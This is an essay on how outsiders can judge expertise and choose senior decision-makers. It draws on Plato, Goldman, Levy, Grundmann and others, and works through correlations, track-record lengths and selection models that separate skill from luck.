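# Judging expertise outside one's own field, and choosing senior decision-makers by rules of thumb

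## Who counts as an expert, and why outsiders have to choose

Judging expertise outside one's own field means deciding whom to believe, hire or put in charge on matters one does not know enough to assess. Patients do it when they choose a surgeon, and company boards do it when they appoint a chief executive. Socrates raises the same problem in Plato's *Charmides*, a dialogue from the fourth century BC (translated by W. R. M. Lamb, 1927), when he asks whether someone who is not a doctor can tell a real doctor from an impostor.

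Socrates argues that only someone who knows medicine can tell whether another person is a doctor. A doctor's knowledge concerns health and disease, so testing him means asking whether what he says about a case is true and whether what he does about it is right. Nobody can judge either without knowing medicine. A person with some general understanding of what knowledge is might see that the doctor knows something, but not that what he knows is medicine. Critias, the other speaker, had hoped that this general understanding could do more. Socrates says that rulers who could recognise who knows what would run a household or a state without error, because they would hand each matter to a person who understood it. He adds that no science that would give them this ability has turned up anywhere.

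Plato's argument shows only that a layman cannot examine a doctor on medical questions. A layman can still count how many of the doctor's patients died, or ask other doctors, and the argument leaves open how good such indirect evidence is.

### Being an expert and being thought one

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, takes up Plato's question and begins by defining an expert as someone who has a large stock of true beliefs about a field and the skills to apply them to new questions. An expert must be better informed than most people, but that is not enough. In a subject where nearly everybody is wrong, a person can be better informed than most just by avoiding a few popular mistakes. Grundmann, in an essay also called *Experts*, illustrates the point with the phrenologist Franz Gall, who was never an expert on personality because nobody can read personality from the shape of a skull. Ptolemy,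 by contrast, was an expert astronomer in his own time, though schoolchildren now know things that he did not.

Goldman discusses intellectual experts, not violinists or billiards players. A definition for hiring has to be broader, because surgeons and managers need practical skill as well as knowledge. In this broader sense, expertise is the knowledge and skill that let a person answer a field's questions or do its tasks better than most people can.

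Goldman calls someone a reputational expert if people widely believe them to be an expert, whether or not the belief is true. Grundmann notes that some geniuses go unrecognised, while charlatans have the reputation without the competence. This matters because reputation is usually most of what outsiders can see.

A novice either has no opinions about a field or does not trust their own opinions enough to use them in judging between experts. People are novices relative to a field, regardless of their intelligence. A physicist can judge another physicist by comparing the other's answers with her own, but when two tax lawyers disagree, she is a novice with no answers of her own to compare with theirs. Nobody can be an expert on everything, as Grundmann says, so every specialist is a novice in nearly every field.

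Specialists may not notice where their field stops. *Why Do Fools Think They Are Wise?* (Patton and Dunning, 2026), the published version of a talk by the psychologist David Dunning, describes students at the end of a university course in psychology and law. 83% of them claimed some knowledge of legal-psychological concepts that the researchers had made up, far more than in a comparison class. Because these were students rather than seasoned professionals, the result only suggests that training can create false confidence near the limits of what people have learned.

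### Why money does not solve the problem

Wentworth (2020) argues in *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth* that a selector, meaning the person or body that chooses an expert or fills a post, cannot escape this problem by paying for the best. An American president can give orders but cannot order the economy to grow. Some people probably know which orders would make it grow, but the president cannot tell them apart from the millions who claim to know and are wrong, many of them sincerely. A billionaire who wants a cure for cancer has the same problem, because money buys the services of whomever the buyer picks, and a buyer who cannot recognise expertise will pick someone who lacks it.

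Wentworth describes knowledge as a bottleneck for rich or powerful people. A factory that makes ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen, but has only a few grams of hydrogen, cannot make more ammonia by adding tons of nitrogen. Similarly, these people have plenty of money, but adding more does not make up for the knowledge they lack.

Wentworth's historical example is Louis XV of France, who died of smallpox in 1774, the year in which a dairy farmer immunised his wife and children with cowpox. The example relies on hindsight, because one farmer's family was weak evidence in 1774, even for a doctor, and the king's trouble was partly that hardly anyone knew the answer yet. Wentworth's general argument is also limited to cases where the buyer cannot recognise expertise. People who know nothing about engines buy cars that run, because they can easily tell when a car does not run. The argument is strongest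 where failure is slow to show or easy to blame on something else.

Selectors could learn the field themselves, but Goldman assumes, reasonably, that time, cost or ability will stop most novices from becoming experts before they have to decide. They could pay an adviser to choose for them, but then they have to choose the adviser. A board that hires a search firm, for example, has to judge search firms instead of chief executives, which may be easier because a search firm makes many placements.

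### Why senior posts are a hard case

A senior decision-maker, such as a chief executive or agency head, is someone appointed to make consequential decisions across several fields. Choosing one is harder than choosing a plumber or even a surgeon.

Senior decision-making spans many fields. The head of a drug company decides on chemistry, clinical trials, regulation, finance and people, and no single specialist could examine a candidate on all of these. The candidate is a novice in most of them too. A thought experiment by Grundmann fits this situation, though he devised it for another purpose. Max knows no advanced mathematics, but his close friend is a world-famous mathematician who answers any question Max asks. Max can therefore give true answers without being a mathematician. Chief executives are in the same position for much of what their organisations do, and this works well as long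 as their advisers are good. Like Plato's ruler, they have to judge experts, so a board has to assess, among other things, how well a candidate does this.

Evidence of a senior decision-maker's skill is also scarce. A weather forecaster makes a forecast every day and learns the result the next morning, but a chief executive may make only a handful of very large decisions in five years, perhaps one acquisition and one new factory. The factory may not show a profit or a loss until after the next appointment. Even then, the selector has to guess how much of the result was due to the chief executive, because a predecessor may have signed the contracts, a deputy may have rescued the project, and interest rates may have mattered more than either.

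### Three different tasks

Judging expertise as an outsider can mean spotting an outright fraud, ranking candidates who are all competent, or recognising the best. People often treat these as one task, but a selector can be good at one and very bad at another.

Spotting a fraud sometimes takes no knowledge of the field. A telephone call to the medical register will expose someone who never qualified as a doctor. Some knowledge of medicine helps in spotting a qualified doctor whose treatments do not work, since the register will not reveal that. In the studies that Dunning described in his talk, people who knew more science were somewhat better at recognising true scientific statements and much better at rejecting false ones. People in general tended to call statements true.

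Ranking competent candidates is harder than ruling out incompetent ones because the differences are smaller. Everyone on a good shortlist has the right degree, good references and fluent answers, and the candidates differ in the part of the work that a novice cannot follow.

People also have trouble recognising the best performers, as Dunning explained in an interview, SmartPlanet's *Q&A*. His group tested people on logical reasoning and then asked them to mark other students' answer sheets, which ranged from terrible to perfect. The judges could tell that a student with four right answers out of twenty had done badly, but they thought that a student with all twenty right had scored 12 or 13. Offering them up to $50 for accurate estimates made no difference. The reason is that a judge who counts an answer as right when it matches his own will credit a perfect sheet with only as many right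 answers as he got himself. These judges had at least worked on similar problems, and the test had known correct answers, which a board choosing a chief executive does not have.

### The length of a record and its quality

Selectors who cannot judge the work infer competence from cues, which are observable signs such as a degree or a confident manner. They often use a heuristic, a simple rule that decides on one or a few cues and ignores the rest. A common heuristic is "Take the candidate with the most experience", but "experience" can mean two different things.

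Length of experience is the number of years a person has spent in a field or post, whatever the results. A track record is how the person's past decisions turned out. In his list of five kinds of evidence available to a novice, Goldman groups work experience with degrees and professional accreditations, as a sign that other people have found someone competent, and lists past successes separately. Twenty years in senior posts show that a series of employers hired and kept the person. Those employers may have had good reasons, or they may also have been relying on length of experience.

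A long career contains more decisions than a short one, so it gives a firmer estimate of a decision-maker's quality if someone has recorded how those decisions turned out. Without the results, the extra years add very little evidence of that kind.

### What a correlation means for a choice between two people

To compare cues one needs a measure of how closely each goes with later performance. The usual measure is the correlation, written *r*. Take a group of people with an interview score and, some years later, a rating of their work. Restate each number as a distance above or below the group's average, using the group's typical spread (its standard deviation) as the unit. Then multiply each person's two restated numbers together and average the products:

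$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum z_{\text{score}}\, z_{\text{performance}}$$

People who are above average on both measures, or below average on both, raise *r*, while people who are high on one and low on the other lower it. *r* lies between −1 and 1, and 0 means that performance does not tend to rise or fall in a straight line with the score. When a selector takes the first measure beforehand and the second is later performance, *r* is called the validity of the first measure.

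An average of products does not correspond to anything people can see or feel, as Liu, Carlson and Kelley (2019) remark in *Common language effect size for correlations*. Dunlap (1994), in *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations*, offered a translation that suits hiring well. Draw two people at random. How often is the one with the higher score also the better performer? If both measures follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, the answer is

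$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(r)}{\pi}$$

The formula comes from geometry. The gap between the two people in score and the gap between them in performance both follow bell curves centred on zero, and the correlation between the gaps is again *r*. With suitable rescaling, all possible pairs of gaps form a round cloud of points on a plane. The first person is ahead on score in one half of the plane and ahead on performance in another half, rotated from the first by an angle of arccos(*r*). The halves overlap in a wedge of angle π/2 + arcsin(*r*). Because the cloud is round, the wedge's share of the points is its angle divided by 2π. A matching wedge on the opposite side holds the cases where the first person is behind on both. Adding the two shares gives the formula.

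| Correlation | Chance that the higher scorer is the better performer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.06 | 52% |
| 0.1 | 53% |
| 0.3 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.7 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 86% |

Wuensch (2015), in the teaching note *CL*, repeats Dunlap's example of fathers and sons, whose heights correlate at 0.40. If Joe is taller than Sam, there is a 63% chance that Joe's son is taller than Sam's son. An employer who chooses between two candidates using a measure with a validity of 0.06, about what researchers have measured for prior work experience, will pick the better one 52 times in a hundred, compared with 50 for a coin toss. With a validity of 0.5, the employer will still pick the worse candidate one time in three.

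These percentages are averages over random pairs, and the chance for a particular pair can be higher or lower. At a correlation of 0.3, a candidate who scores two standard deviations above a rival has a 67% chance of being the better performer. If the gap is a fifth of a standard deviation, as it may well be between two finalists, the chance is 52%. An employer that makes a thousand choices between pairs of candidates with 60% accuracy will get about a hundred more of them right than by tossing coins, which is worth a good deal of money. With the same accuracy, a board that appoints only one chief executive still has a 40% chance of picking the worse of two candidates.

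Longer shortlists make it even harder to find the very best person. The essay *Why the tails come apart* explains that unless two measures agree almost perfectly, the extreme cases on one are seldom the extreme cases on the other, which is why the best basketball players are not the tallest. With ten candidates and a correlation of 0.25 between score and performance, the top scorer is the best performer about 18% of the time, compared with 10% for a candidate picked at random. Raising the 18% to 50% would take a correlation of about 0.78. At 0.25, the top scorer is still a sensible choice, with an expected performance at about the 65th percentile of the field the ten came from.

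## Philosophical arguments about whether a novice can choose well

Socrates argued that only a doctor can examine a doctor. In a modern counterpart to this argument, a novice who believes one expert over another seems to have no good reason for the choice.

The philosopher John Hardwig wrote about reliance on experts in 1985 and 1991. Goldman reports that Hardwig thought laypeople can gain knowledge by trusting experts, but that their trust is blind because they lack the experts' reasons. According to Alves and Posselt's *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a Portuguese-language survey of the debate, he also thought that being rational sometimes means taking an authority's word uncritically.

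Goldman replies that a novice can lack an expert's reasons for a claim and still have reasons to think that the expert's reasons are good. He imagines someone resting in a parked car with their eyes closed while a man nearby describes the passing traffic. The listener has some reason to believe the man, but loses that reason when they open their eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold. The listener can learn this about the speaker without checking his descriptions against the traffic.

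Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use to judge an expert: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. He calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed". Levy (2024) reviews the same list in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* and is more pessimistic, arguing that a novice would need expertise to apply any of the five where it matters.

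### What a novice can learn from an argument

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if a novice cannot tell from their own knowledge whether it is true, and exoteric if they can. Some esoteric statements use words the novice does not know. Others are clear, such as "This drug halves the risk of a stroke", but the novice cannot check them. Most of an expert's premises are esoteric, and a novice has trouble judging how strongly they support the conclusion.

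This makes it hard for a listener to get what Goldman calls direct justification, which requires seeing for themselves that the premises are true and that the conclusion follows. Indirect justification comes from how people argue. Suppose one expert answers every piece of evidence her opponent offers, and the opponent never answers hers. A novice cannot tell whether her answers are any good, but Goldman thinks the pattern is some sign that she knows more, because greater knowledge would explain it. He treats quick and fluent replies as a much weaker sign, since a good coach can teach them.

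A good coach can also teach someone to answer every objection. Inferring knowledge from debate performance works only if knowledge explains the performance better than practice does, and a novice can't judge that without already knowing something about the two speakers. Levy expects well-prepared debaters to outperform real experts every time, unless the experts are also skilled debaters. Grundmann gives debate performance no substantial weight as a criterion. He considers counting only good objections and correct answers, but it takes an expert to identify them. Experiments on how far fluency misleads listeners are discussed later.

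Grundmann describes a German television debate from January 2019 about whether nitrogen oxides, which diesel cars emit, are harmful at concentrations around the legal limit. Dieter Köhler, a chest specialist, was quick-witted and had an argument anyone could follow. If such small amounts were dangerous, he said, smokers, who inhale a million times the concentration, would be dead within months. His opponent, an epidemiologist, argued awkwardly and cited many studies. Both men were professors, and Köhler came across as slightly more convincing. Grundmann points out that viewers could have quickly learned from Wikipedia that the epidemiologist did research on nitrogen oxides and that Köhler, a hospital director, never had. Most scientists in the field also sided with the epidemiologist.

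The example is less reassuring than Grundmann suggests. Köhler had written a textbook on lung disease, and the question was about lungs. To rule him out as the relevant expert, a viewer had to know that the question was one for people who study pollution across whole populations, which is itself knowledge about the field.

### What agreement adds

Goldman objects to simply trusting the larger group, as most people would if nine engineers said a bridge was safe and one said it was not. His example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers who repeat the guru's opinion give a novice no more reason to accept it than the guru gave alone.

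Goldman supports this with a calculation. Let *H* be the disputed claim, and let *X* and *Y* stand for the facts that two experts, X and Y, believe it. Their agreement is evidence for *H* to the extent that it is likelier if *H* is true than if *H* is false:

$$\frac{P(X \text{ and } Y \mid H)}{P(X \text{ and } Y \mid \text{not-}H)} = \frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not-}H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not-}H)}$$

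The fraction just after the equals sign is the weight of X's opinion alone, and the last fraction is what Y's agreement adds. If Y is a slavish follower of X, Y is certain to agree whether X is right or wrong, so the last fraction is 1 divided by 1 and changes nothing. The same happens if Y goes along with X 80% of the time regardless of whether *H* is true, because 0.8 divided by 0.8 is also 1. Under Goldman's independence condition, Y's agreement counts only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong.

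Suppose a novice thinks *H* is as likely as not, and X, who is right four times in five, says *H* is true. X's opinion raises the probability of *H* to 80%. If a second, equally reliable expert independently agrees, it rises to 94%. If a thousand followers merely repeat X's opinion, it stays at 80%. Now suppose the only other opinion comes from a colleague who reviews X's reasoning, and who endorses it nine times in ten when X is right and six times in ten when X is wrong. The colleague's endorsement raises the probability from 80% to 86%.

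To judge well from how many experts take each side, a novice has to know how those experts formed their opinions. Goldman thinks novices can often presume some independence among scientists, because scientists habitually criticise each other. If nearly all the other experts take one side, that may be enough to justify agreeing with them. If they split more evenly, a smaller group that is more reliable and more independent can outweigh a larger one. Goldman would not tell a novice to side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists.

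Experts can fail the condition even if they have never met. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, imagines millions of people who tell the sex of a chicken from its strut, by a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody ever misapplies. One woman uses head movements instead, which are equally reliable. They all look at the same chicken, and the millions say it is male while the woman says it is female. An onlooker should think the two about equally likely, because one person's judgment from the strut is enough to predict what the rest of the millions will say. For Barnett, an opinion adds nothing if someone who knew how the experts worked could have predicted it with certainty from the opinions already counted. By this test, ten doctors who apply the same textbook rule may provide little more evidence than one doctor.

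Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, argues that opinions taken from other people can have some worth, and gives a qualified defence of siding with the larger number of experts. One of his examples, as Alves and Posselt retell it, is a weather forecaster whose predictions other people repeat because they know she has been right before. These people may be good at judging forecasters even if they are bad at forecasting the weather. Coady calls the ability to recognise experts meta-expertise. Alexandra (2014), in a review of Coady's later book *What to Believe Now*, finds the point persuasive and explains how it applies to climate change. Even if most climate scientists had taken their view from a few colleagues, their choice of whom to follow would be evidence for that view, because they are well placed to know which colleagues to trust.

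Coady is right about the forecaster, but the example fits Goldman's formula better than the dispute suggests. Suppose the forecaster is either good (right 90% of the time) or useless (right half the time), and a novice considers both equally likely. When she predicts rain on a day when rain and sun are equally likely, the novice should put the chance of rain at 70%. A neighbour who has looked into her past forecasts repeats a good forecaster's predictions 90% of the time and a useless one's 30% of the time. If he repeats today's, the novice should raise the chance of rain to 80%, even though the neighbour knows nothing about the weather. His agreement counts, and meets Goldman's condition, because a forecaster who is right today is more likely to be good, and he is more likely to repeat a good forecaster's predictions.

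Barnett discusses a similar case, in which a student checks whether a classmate is reliable and then copies her exam answer. The copied answer is evidence that the check went well, but only for an onlooker who does not already know the result.

Followers count as evidence of a leader's competence when they chose the leader for that competence, and a novice has to find out whether they did. Coady himself discusses what economists call information cascades, in which people set aside their own information and follow those who chose before them, so the number of followers grows without adding evidence.

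Levy doubts that a novice can tell healthy reliance among scientists from groupthink. Scientists have to rely on each other. Co-authors often cannot repeat each other's part of the work, and a biologist with no special knowledge of evolutionary theory still takes it as given. How much reliance is healthy varies by field, and only an insider can judge it. Many climate sceptics, for example, admit that most climate scientists disagree with them but attribute the scientists' agreement to groupthink, which a novice cannot easily refute.

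### Who vouches for the people who vouch

A novice can ask a third party who knows the field, or rely on degrees and professional accreditations, which Goldman regards as appraisals of the same kind. Examiners pass students who have mastered the methods and facts the examiners consider fundamental. A degree is therefore a sign of agreement with the examiners, and is only as reliable as they are competent. Grundmann notes that astrology, phrenology and alchemy were all teachable, and their pupils often went on to teach them successfully. A diploma in phrenology would have been good evidence that its holder had learned phrenology, but not that phrenology was true.

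A novice who relies on a degree, then, has to know that the examiners are competent. An accrediting body may vouch for them, but it is staffed by other experts, and someone has to vouch for those experts too, so the novice faces the original question again at every step. Levy adds that people who disagree about which expert to trust will seldom agree about which judges of experts to trust. Groups that want to keep a dispute going set up their own institutions and prizes and recruit people whose credentials are beyond question. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, lent his name to such campaigns.

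Credentials also go out of date. Grundmann's example is Peter Duesberg, who made his name as a virologist and later denied that HIV causes AIDS.

Credentials can still be useful despite the regress, but they need outside support, which Goldman finds in track records. If novices can confirm for themselves, by checking track records, that a few people are experts, those experts can vouch for the students they train and the colleagues they respect.

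### Interests and biases

An expert's interests are often the easiest thing for a novice to find out. Goldman says that if two experts disagree and only one profits from being believed, a novice with no other evidence should trust the other. He cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

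Those figures are a good reason to discount a favourable report from a company, but a reader cannot work out from them how much to discount it. Companies may have paid mainly for studies of drugs they already expected to do well, and someone outside the industry cannot easily tell how much of the gap comes from that.

A known interest is a reason to doubt an expert, but the absence of one is not a reason to trust them, since plenty of honest and disinterested people also know nothing about the subject, as Grundmann observes. In many disputes, both sides have interests. Levy points out that climate scientists depend on grants and care about prestige, so a sceptic can accuse them of bias just as they accuse the sceptic. Levy does not think the two cases are equal, but he thinks a novice who seriously wonders whom to trust cannot establish that they are unequal. Judging bias is even harder when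 a whole field shares it, because the other experts a novice might consult will have it too. This can happen when everyone in the field gains from exaggerating how strong its findings are.

### How an eclipse makes a claim checkable

Goldman thinks that an expert's track record may be the best evidence a novice can get. He argues that a novice who cannot judge an expert's answers to questions in the field may later become able to, because a statement is esoteric only for people in a certain position, and their position can change.

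His example is the statement that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. Hardly anyone alive in 2000 could do more than guess whether it was true, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day will know. If an astronomer makes many such predictions and they keep coming true, a novice can conclude that she has some method that other people lack, without needing to understand it.

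Repairs work in the same way. The owner of a broken air conditioner does not know how to fix it, but can feel the cold air after the mechanic has been. Success is unlikely to be luck when the number of possible answers is enormous, as it was for the engineers who had to find a series of steps that would land a spacecraft on the moon. Many track records are far less clear, and the next section covers how to calculate how long they must be to rule out luck.

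A novice must be able to obtain an expert's track record and recognise success in it. A juror listening to two expert witnesses usually cannot obtain the record. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen has pointed out that some fields have no outside check of this kind. Grundmann lists history, politics, mathematics, philosophy and biology as subjects that do not make suitable predictions. Biology does not belong on the list, because a farmer can see whether a new variety of wheat resists disease. In philosophy, though, it is hard to think of a claim that a novice could ever check by looking, so someone who picks a bad guide may never find out.

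Even in practical matters, the visible result may not be the one that counts. Levy points out that new brake pads that work show that a mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that the old ones needed replacing. To find that out, a customer would have to know what happens to similar drivers who go to other mechanics. Levy's harder example is the COVID-19 lockdowns, which probably prevented many deaths from the virus but probably also did economic and psychological harm. Experts still disagree about whether the benefits outweighed the harm, and a novice cannot use a record to choose between experts who disagree about what the record is. Many decisions by chief executives are like this. Anyone can see that a merger went through and what the company earned afterwards, but not what it would have earned without the merger.

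### Anderson and Grundmann on what laypeople can manage

Elizabeth Anderson, in a 2011 paper on science and democracy, was more hopeful than Goldman. As Levy reports, she argued that citizens who cannot judge the science can still judge the scientists, with little more than a web search. She ranked people in ascending order from those with a bachelor's degree to those with a master's, those with a doctorate, active researchers, and winners of major grants and awards. She also gave warning signs, which Grundmann repeats, such as misrepresenting opponents, cherry-picking evidence and avoiding peer review. In her view, the main difficulty is that people do not always use these tests, especially when they are politically divided.

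Anderson's ladder is useful for ruling people out but much less useful for ranking people near the top, and lasting disputes have such people on both sides. The same problem arises when choosing from a shortlist for a senior post.

Grundmann keeps only two of the tests. He notes that agreement is a good guide only if the people who agree are experts, so a novice has to identify experts before counting them. He avoids this circle by starting from science as an institution. When science works properly, it admits people with training or talent, rewards rigour, lets its members compete openly and excludes no position in advance. He thinks laypeople know this about science, so they can treat its members as experts in a minimal sense and follow whatever most of them agree on. They should stop if they learn that the institution has broken down, as Soviet biology did under Lysenko.

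This is sensible advice about climate change or vaccines, but it requires a layperson to know that science is working properly, which sceptics usually dispute. It also offers little help in choosing someone to run an organisation, because chief executives don't belong to a community with admission standards like those of physics, and there is seldom a consensus about what a particular company should do next.

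### Levy's case for giving up the problem

Philosophers call it epistemic trespassing when an expert in one field relies on their own assessment to settle a question in another. Such experts are usually unreliable and often do not know it. Levy's general argument is that a novice who uses Goldman's tests to settle a dispute between experts is doing much the same thing. The novice has to judge how a field works to decide whether a consensus is independent enough, or whether a physicist is out of his depth on climate. Climate science draws on physics, so a physicist who speaks about it is not obviously a trespasser.

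Levy accepts that people use the tests and often gain knowledge by doing so. In his view, the tests extend trust that people already have. Someone who trusts the well-known universities will trust the professors they appoint. A person who trusts other institutions can check credentials and funding just as carefully and end up believing the opposite. Telling that person to check again will not help. Levy would rather change what people see around them, so that reliable sources are easier to notice than unreliable ones. He compares this with the trade associations, stock exchanges and laws that developed once buyers no longer knew sellers personally.

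The argument is strong for the cases Levy has in mind, which are long public disputes, including some where people fund the confusion. But these cases are an unusual sample, because, as Levy says, disputes tend not to last when the record is open and easy to understand. The disputes that do last are mostly ones in which the tests have already failed, so they are poor evidence of how often the tests work. A homeowner who asks three neighbours whether their electrician's wiring still works is not trespassing. Neither is a board that asks whether a candidate's last two factories opened on time, although Levy's argument does apply if the board asks whether the factories were a good idea.

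In *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, Watson (2025) argues that the public is not equipped to settle disagreements between experts. Watson is answering Giubilini, Gur-Arie and Jamrozik, who argued in the same year that nobody has an expert's authority without being a reputational expert, meaning someone the public regards as an expert. Their view seems to confuse authority with skill, since a surgeon whom nobody trusts may have no authority over patients but still know how to operate.

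### Trusting whoever has the best record

Levy and Grundmann both doubt that novices can get or read track records. Huang, in *Track Records*, asks what would happen if everyone could see every record and nobody made a mistake in reading one. The answer comes from a computer simulation in which a community of scientists tries to work out how often a biased coin lands heads. There are six possibilities, from never to always in steps of 20 percentage points. In each round every scientist tosses the coin once and updates their beliefs, some more accurately than others. They also consult the colleagues whose predictions have been best so far. The most demanding listen to the top 5% and the least demanding to the top half. A scientist's new degree of belief in a possibility *H* is a weighted average:

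$$P_{\text{new}}(H) = c\,P_{\text{own evidence}}(H) + (1-c)\,P_{\text{colleagues}}(H)$$

The weight *c* varies among scientists, from 0 for one who relies entirely on colleagues to 1 for one who ignores everybody else.

Huang ran the simulation 600 times and compared it with a version in which the scientists ranked one another by record but formed their beliefs alone. Listening to the colleagues with the best records made the community less accurate on average. It also greatly weakened the link between a scientist's recognition and the accuracy of their beliefs.

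Early luck explains most of this. After a few tosses, some scientists have excellent records by chance, and others start to copy them, which spreads their errors. Later the records are long enough to be informative, but by then the scientists believe nearly the same thing and make nearly the same predictions, so the records can't show who is more accurate. The loss of accuracy is therefore more serious than the weaker link between recognition and accuracy, since picking the best of a group who nearly agree gains little.

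Huang tried two remedies. Accuracy improved greatly when the scientists waited until the 51st toss before listening to anyone. It improved only a little when half of them chose their informants at random, because some were then listening to people with poor records. Huang notes that waiting is often impractical because many fields produce results slowly and at great expense.

This model's result is relevant to novices who rely on a field's own opinion of its members, as Goldman and Grundmann advise, because a field can give its highest standing to people who were lucky early. It does not show that a complete novice does badly by following the best record, since the agents in the model are scientists with evidence of their own. The result also depends on how fast people learn whom to trust. Huang describes a model by Bruner and Holman in which agents see only the results of the people they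 consulted and shift their trust gradually, and the unreliable agents end up consulting the reliable ones.

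## How much a track record can show: calculations and the hiring of fund managers

In Huang's simulation, scientists formed more accurate beliefs when they waited until the 51st coin toss before trusting anyone's record. A selector has to wait longer when skilled people do only slightly better than chance, and in many senior posts the wait would be longer than a career.

### How many decisions separate skill from luck

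Suppose people who guess get half of their decisions right, and a skilled person gets 60% right. A selector wants a statistical test that will wrongly declare a guesser better or worse than chance only 5% of the time, and will detect a skilled person 80% of the time. The number of independent decisions this takes is approximately

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4}}{0.6-0.5}\right)^2 \approx 194$$

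The square roots measure how much the result of a single decision varies, for a guesser and for a skilled person. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the bell-curve values for the 5% and the 80%. Halving the gap between the two success rates roughly quadruples the number of decisions needed.

| Skilled person's success rate (guessers: 50%) | Decisions needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | 783 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 70% | 47 |
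| 80% | 20 |

A weather forecaster makes 194 daily forecasts in a little over six months, but a chief executive who makes four major decisions a year would need about 48 years to make that many.

Even 48 years is optimistic, because the formula assumes that the decisions are independent. An executive who opens five factories in expectation of the same boom has made close to a single bet. If the results of *n* decisions all correlate with one another at ρ, they provide about as much evidence as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent decisions, so ten decisions with a correlation of 0.3 provide less evidence than three independent ones. The selector also has to know how often someone guessing would succeed. If 70% of acquisitions in a growing industry pay off regardless of who makes them, a 70% success rate is no evidence of skill.

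### What a short record is worth

A board can't wait for 194 decisions, and it doesn't need that much certainty to prefer one candidate to another. It can ask how far a short record should change its opinion.

Suppose one candidate in ten has the 60% success rate and the rest have 50%. Each success multiplies the odds that a candidate is skilled by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and each failure multiplies them by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. A candidate with seven successes in ten decisions therefore has odds of

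$$\frac{1}{9} \times 1.2^7 \times 0.8^3 \approx \frac{1.83}{9}$$

which is a probability of about 17%, up from 10%. Other things being equal, the board should prefer this candidate to one with no record, but the candidate is still probably no better than a guesser. Even ten successes out of ten raise the probability only to 41%. A skilled candidate would typically need about 220 decisions to bring it to 90%.

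The number of people who tried matters too. If 1,000 people guess the answers to ten even-odds questions, about one of them will get all ten right, and about eleven will get at least nine. Someone who hears only about the perfect score may take it for skill. *Do Any Economists Have Superior Forecasting Skills?* allows for this kind of luck in a large set of Bloomberg survey forecasts of US economic data, and finds very little evidence that any individual forecaster can beat the simple average of the others. An average is hard to beat because individual errors partly cancel out, so the forecasters may still know a good deal about the economy. But a client would have little reason to pay extra for the one with the best record.

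### What years in a post are worth

Length of experience, without any results, is evidence of skill only if poor performers leave sooner than good ones. Suppose 95% of good performers and 90% of poor ones keep their posts each year, and one in ten people is good at the start. After ten years the odds that a survivor is good are

$$\frac{1}{9} \times \left(\frac{0.95}{0.90}\right)^{10} \approx \frac{1.72}{9}$$

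or a probability of about 16%. In this example, ten years in a post are worth almost as much as seven successes in ten decisions, and twenty years would raise the probability to 25%. If good and poor performers survive at the same rate, it stays at 10% however long the career. If the rates are the other way round, perhaps because rivals hire the good ones away, ten years lower it to 6%.

These survival rates are invented, and a selector will seldom know the real ones. But a selector can often find out whether a former employer ever removed anyone from the post, and why. Twenty years at an organisation that never dismisses anyone is weak evidence of quality, although the candidate may have learned something there. The report later discusses how well experience predicts job performance in practice.

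The calculation also treats each year as a new test, but luck sometimes lasts for years, as when an executive inherits a product that would sell well under anyone. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) simulated this in *When More Selection Is Worse*, using 50 firms. Half of new firms have a skill of 1 and half have a skill of 0. A firm's performance is its skill plus a random amount of luck, which is set when the firm enters and never changes. Each period, new firms replace the worst-performing 10%.

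When luck followed the bell curve, the share of highly skilled firms kept rising. When it followed a distribution with long tails, where enormous strokes of luck are rare but far more common than under the bell curve, the share rose at first and then fell back almost to the original 50%, so firms that had survived 100 periods were less likely to be highly skilled than firms that had survived 20.

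The chance that a firm with a given performance is highly skilled explains the difference. It follows from the two distributions that Denrell and colleagues used:

| Performance | Chance of high skill, bell-curve luck | Chance of high skill, long-tailed luck |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.6 | 75% | 72% |
| 4 | 97% | 63% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 55% |

With long-tailed luck, a firm needs extreme luck to reach a performance of 10, and a skill of 1 hardly helps. The firms that survive longest are those with the most extreme performances, so their survival is weak evidence of skill. When Denrell and colleagues let firms draw new luck in every period, the share of skilled firms rose steadily under both distributions, because a firm had to pass a separate test each time. A long career is therefore better evidence of skill if the person has succeeded in several unrelated jobs than if everything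 followed from one lucky appointment.

### Why the best record may not belong to the best person

Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu had reached a related result in 2012. In their model, early success makes later success more likely, and this effect is stronger in some situations than in others. Denrell explains that an extreme performance is then a sign that the effect was strong, and that people with moderately high performance can have the highest expected skill.

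Suppose, for example, that half of all managers are good and succeed 70% of the time, while the others succeed 50% of the time. In half of all posts, each result depends only on the manager. In the other half, the first result settles all the later ones, because an early success brings a bigger budget and better staff. A selector who doesn't know which kind of post a manager held should put the chance that the manager is good at 93% after nine successes in ten, but only 59% after ten in ten. A record of nine successes and one failure must come from a post where each result depended on the manager, whereas most perfect records come from posts where the first success guaranteed the rest.

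Once the selector knows which kind of post a manager held, a better record never makes that manager less likely to be good. A board should therefore find out how much a candidate's later successes depended on the early ones, instead of marking down everyone with an outstanding record.

The same problem can arise when clients choose a firm by its popularity. Denrell and Liu show in *The Outcome-Quality Dip* that a higher market share may indicate lower expected quality if buyers care about popularity as well as quality.

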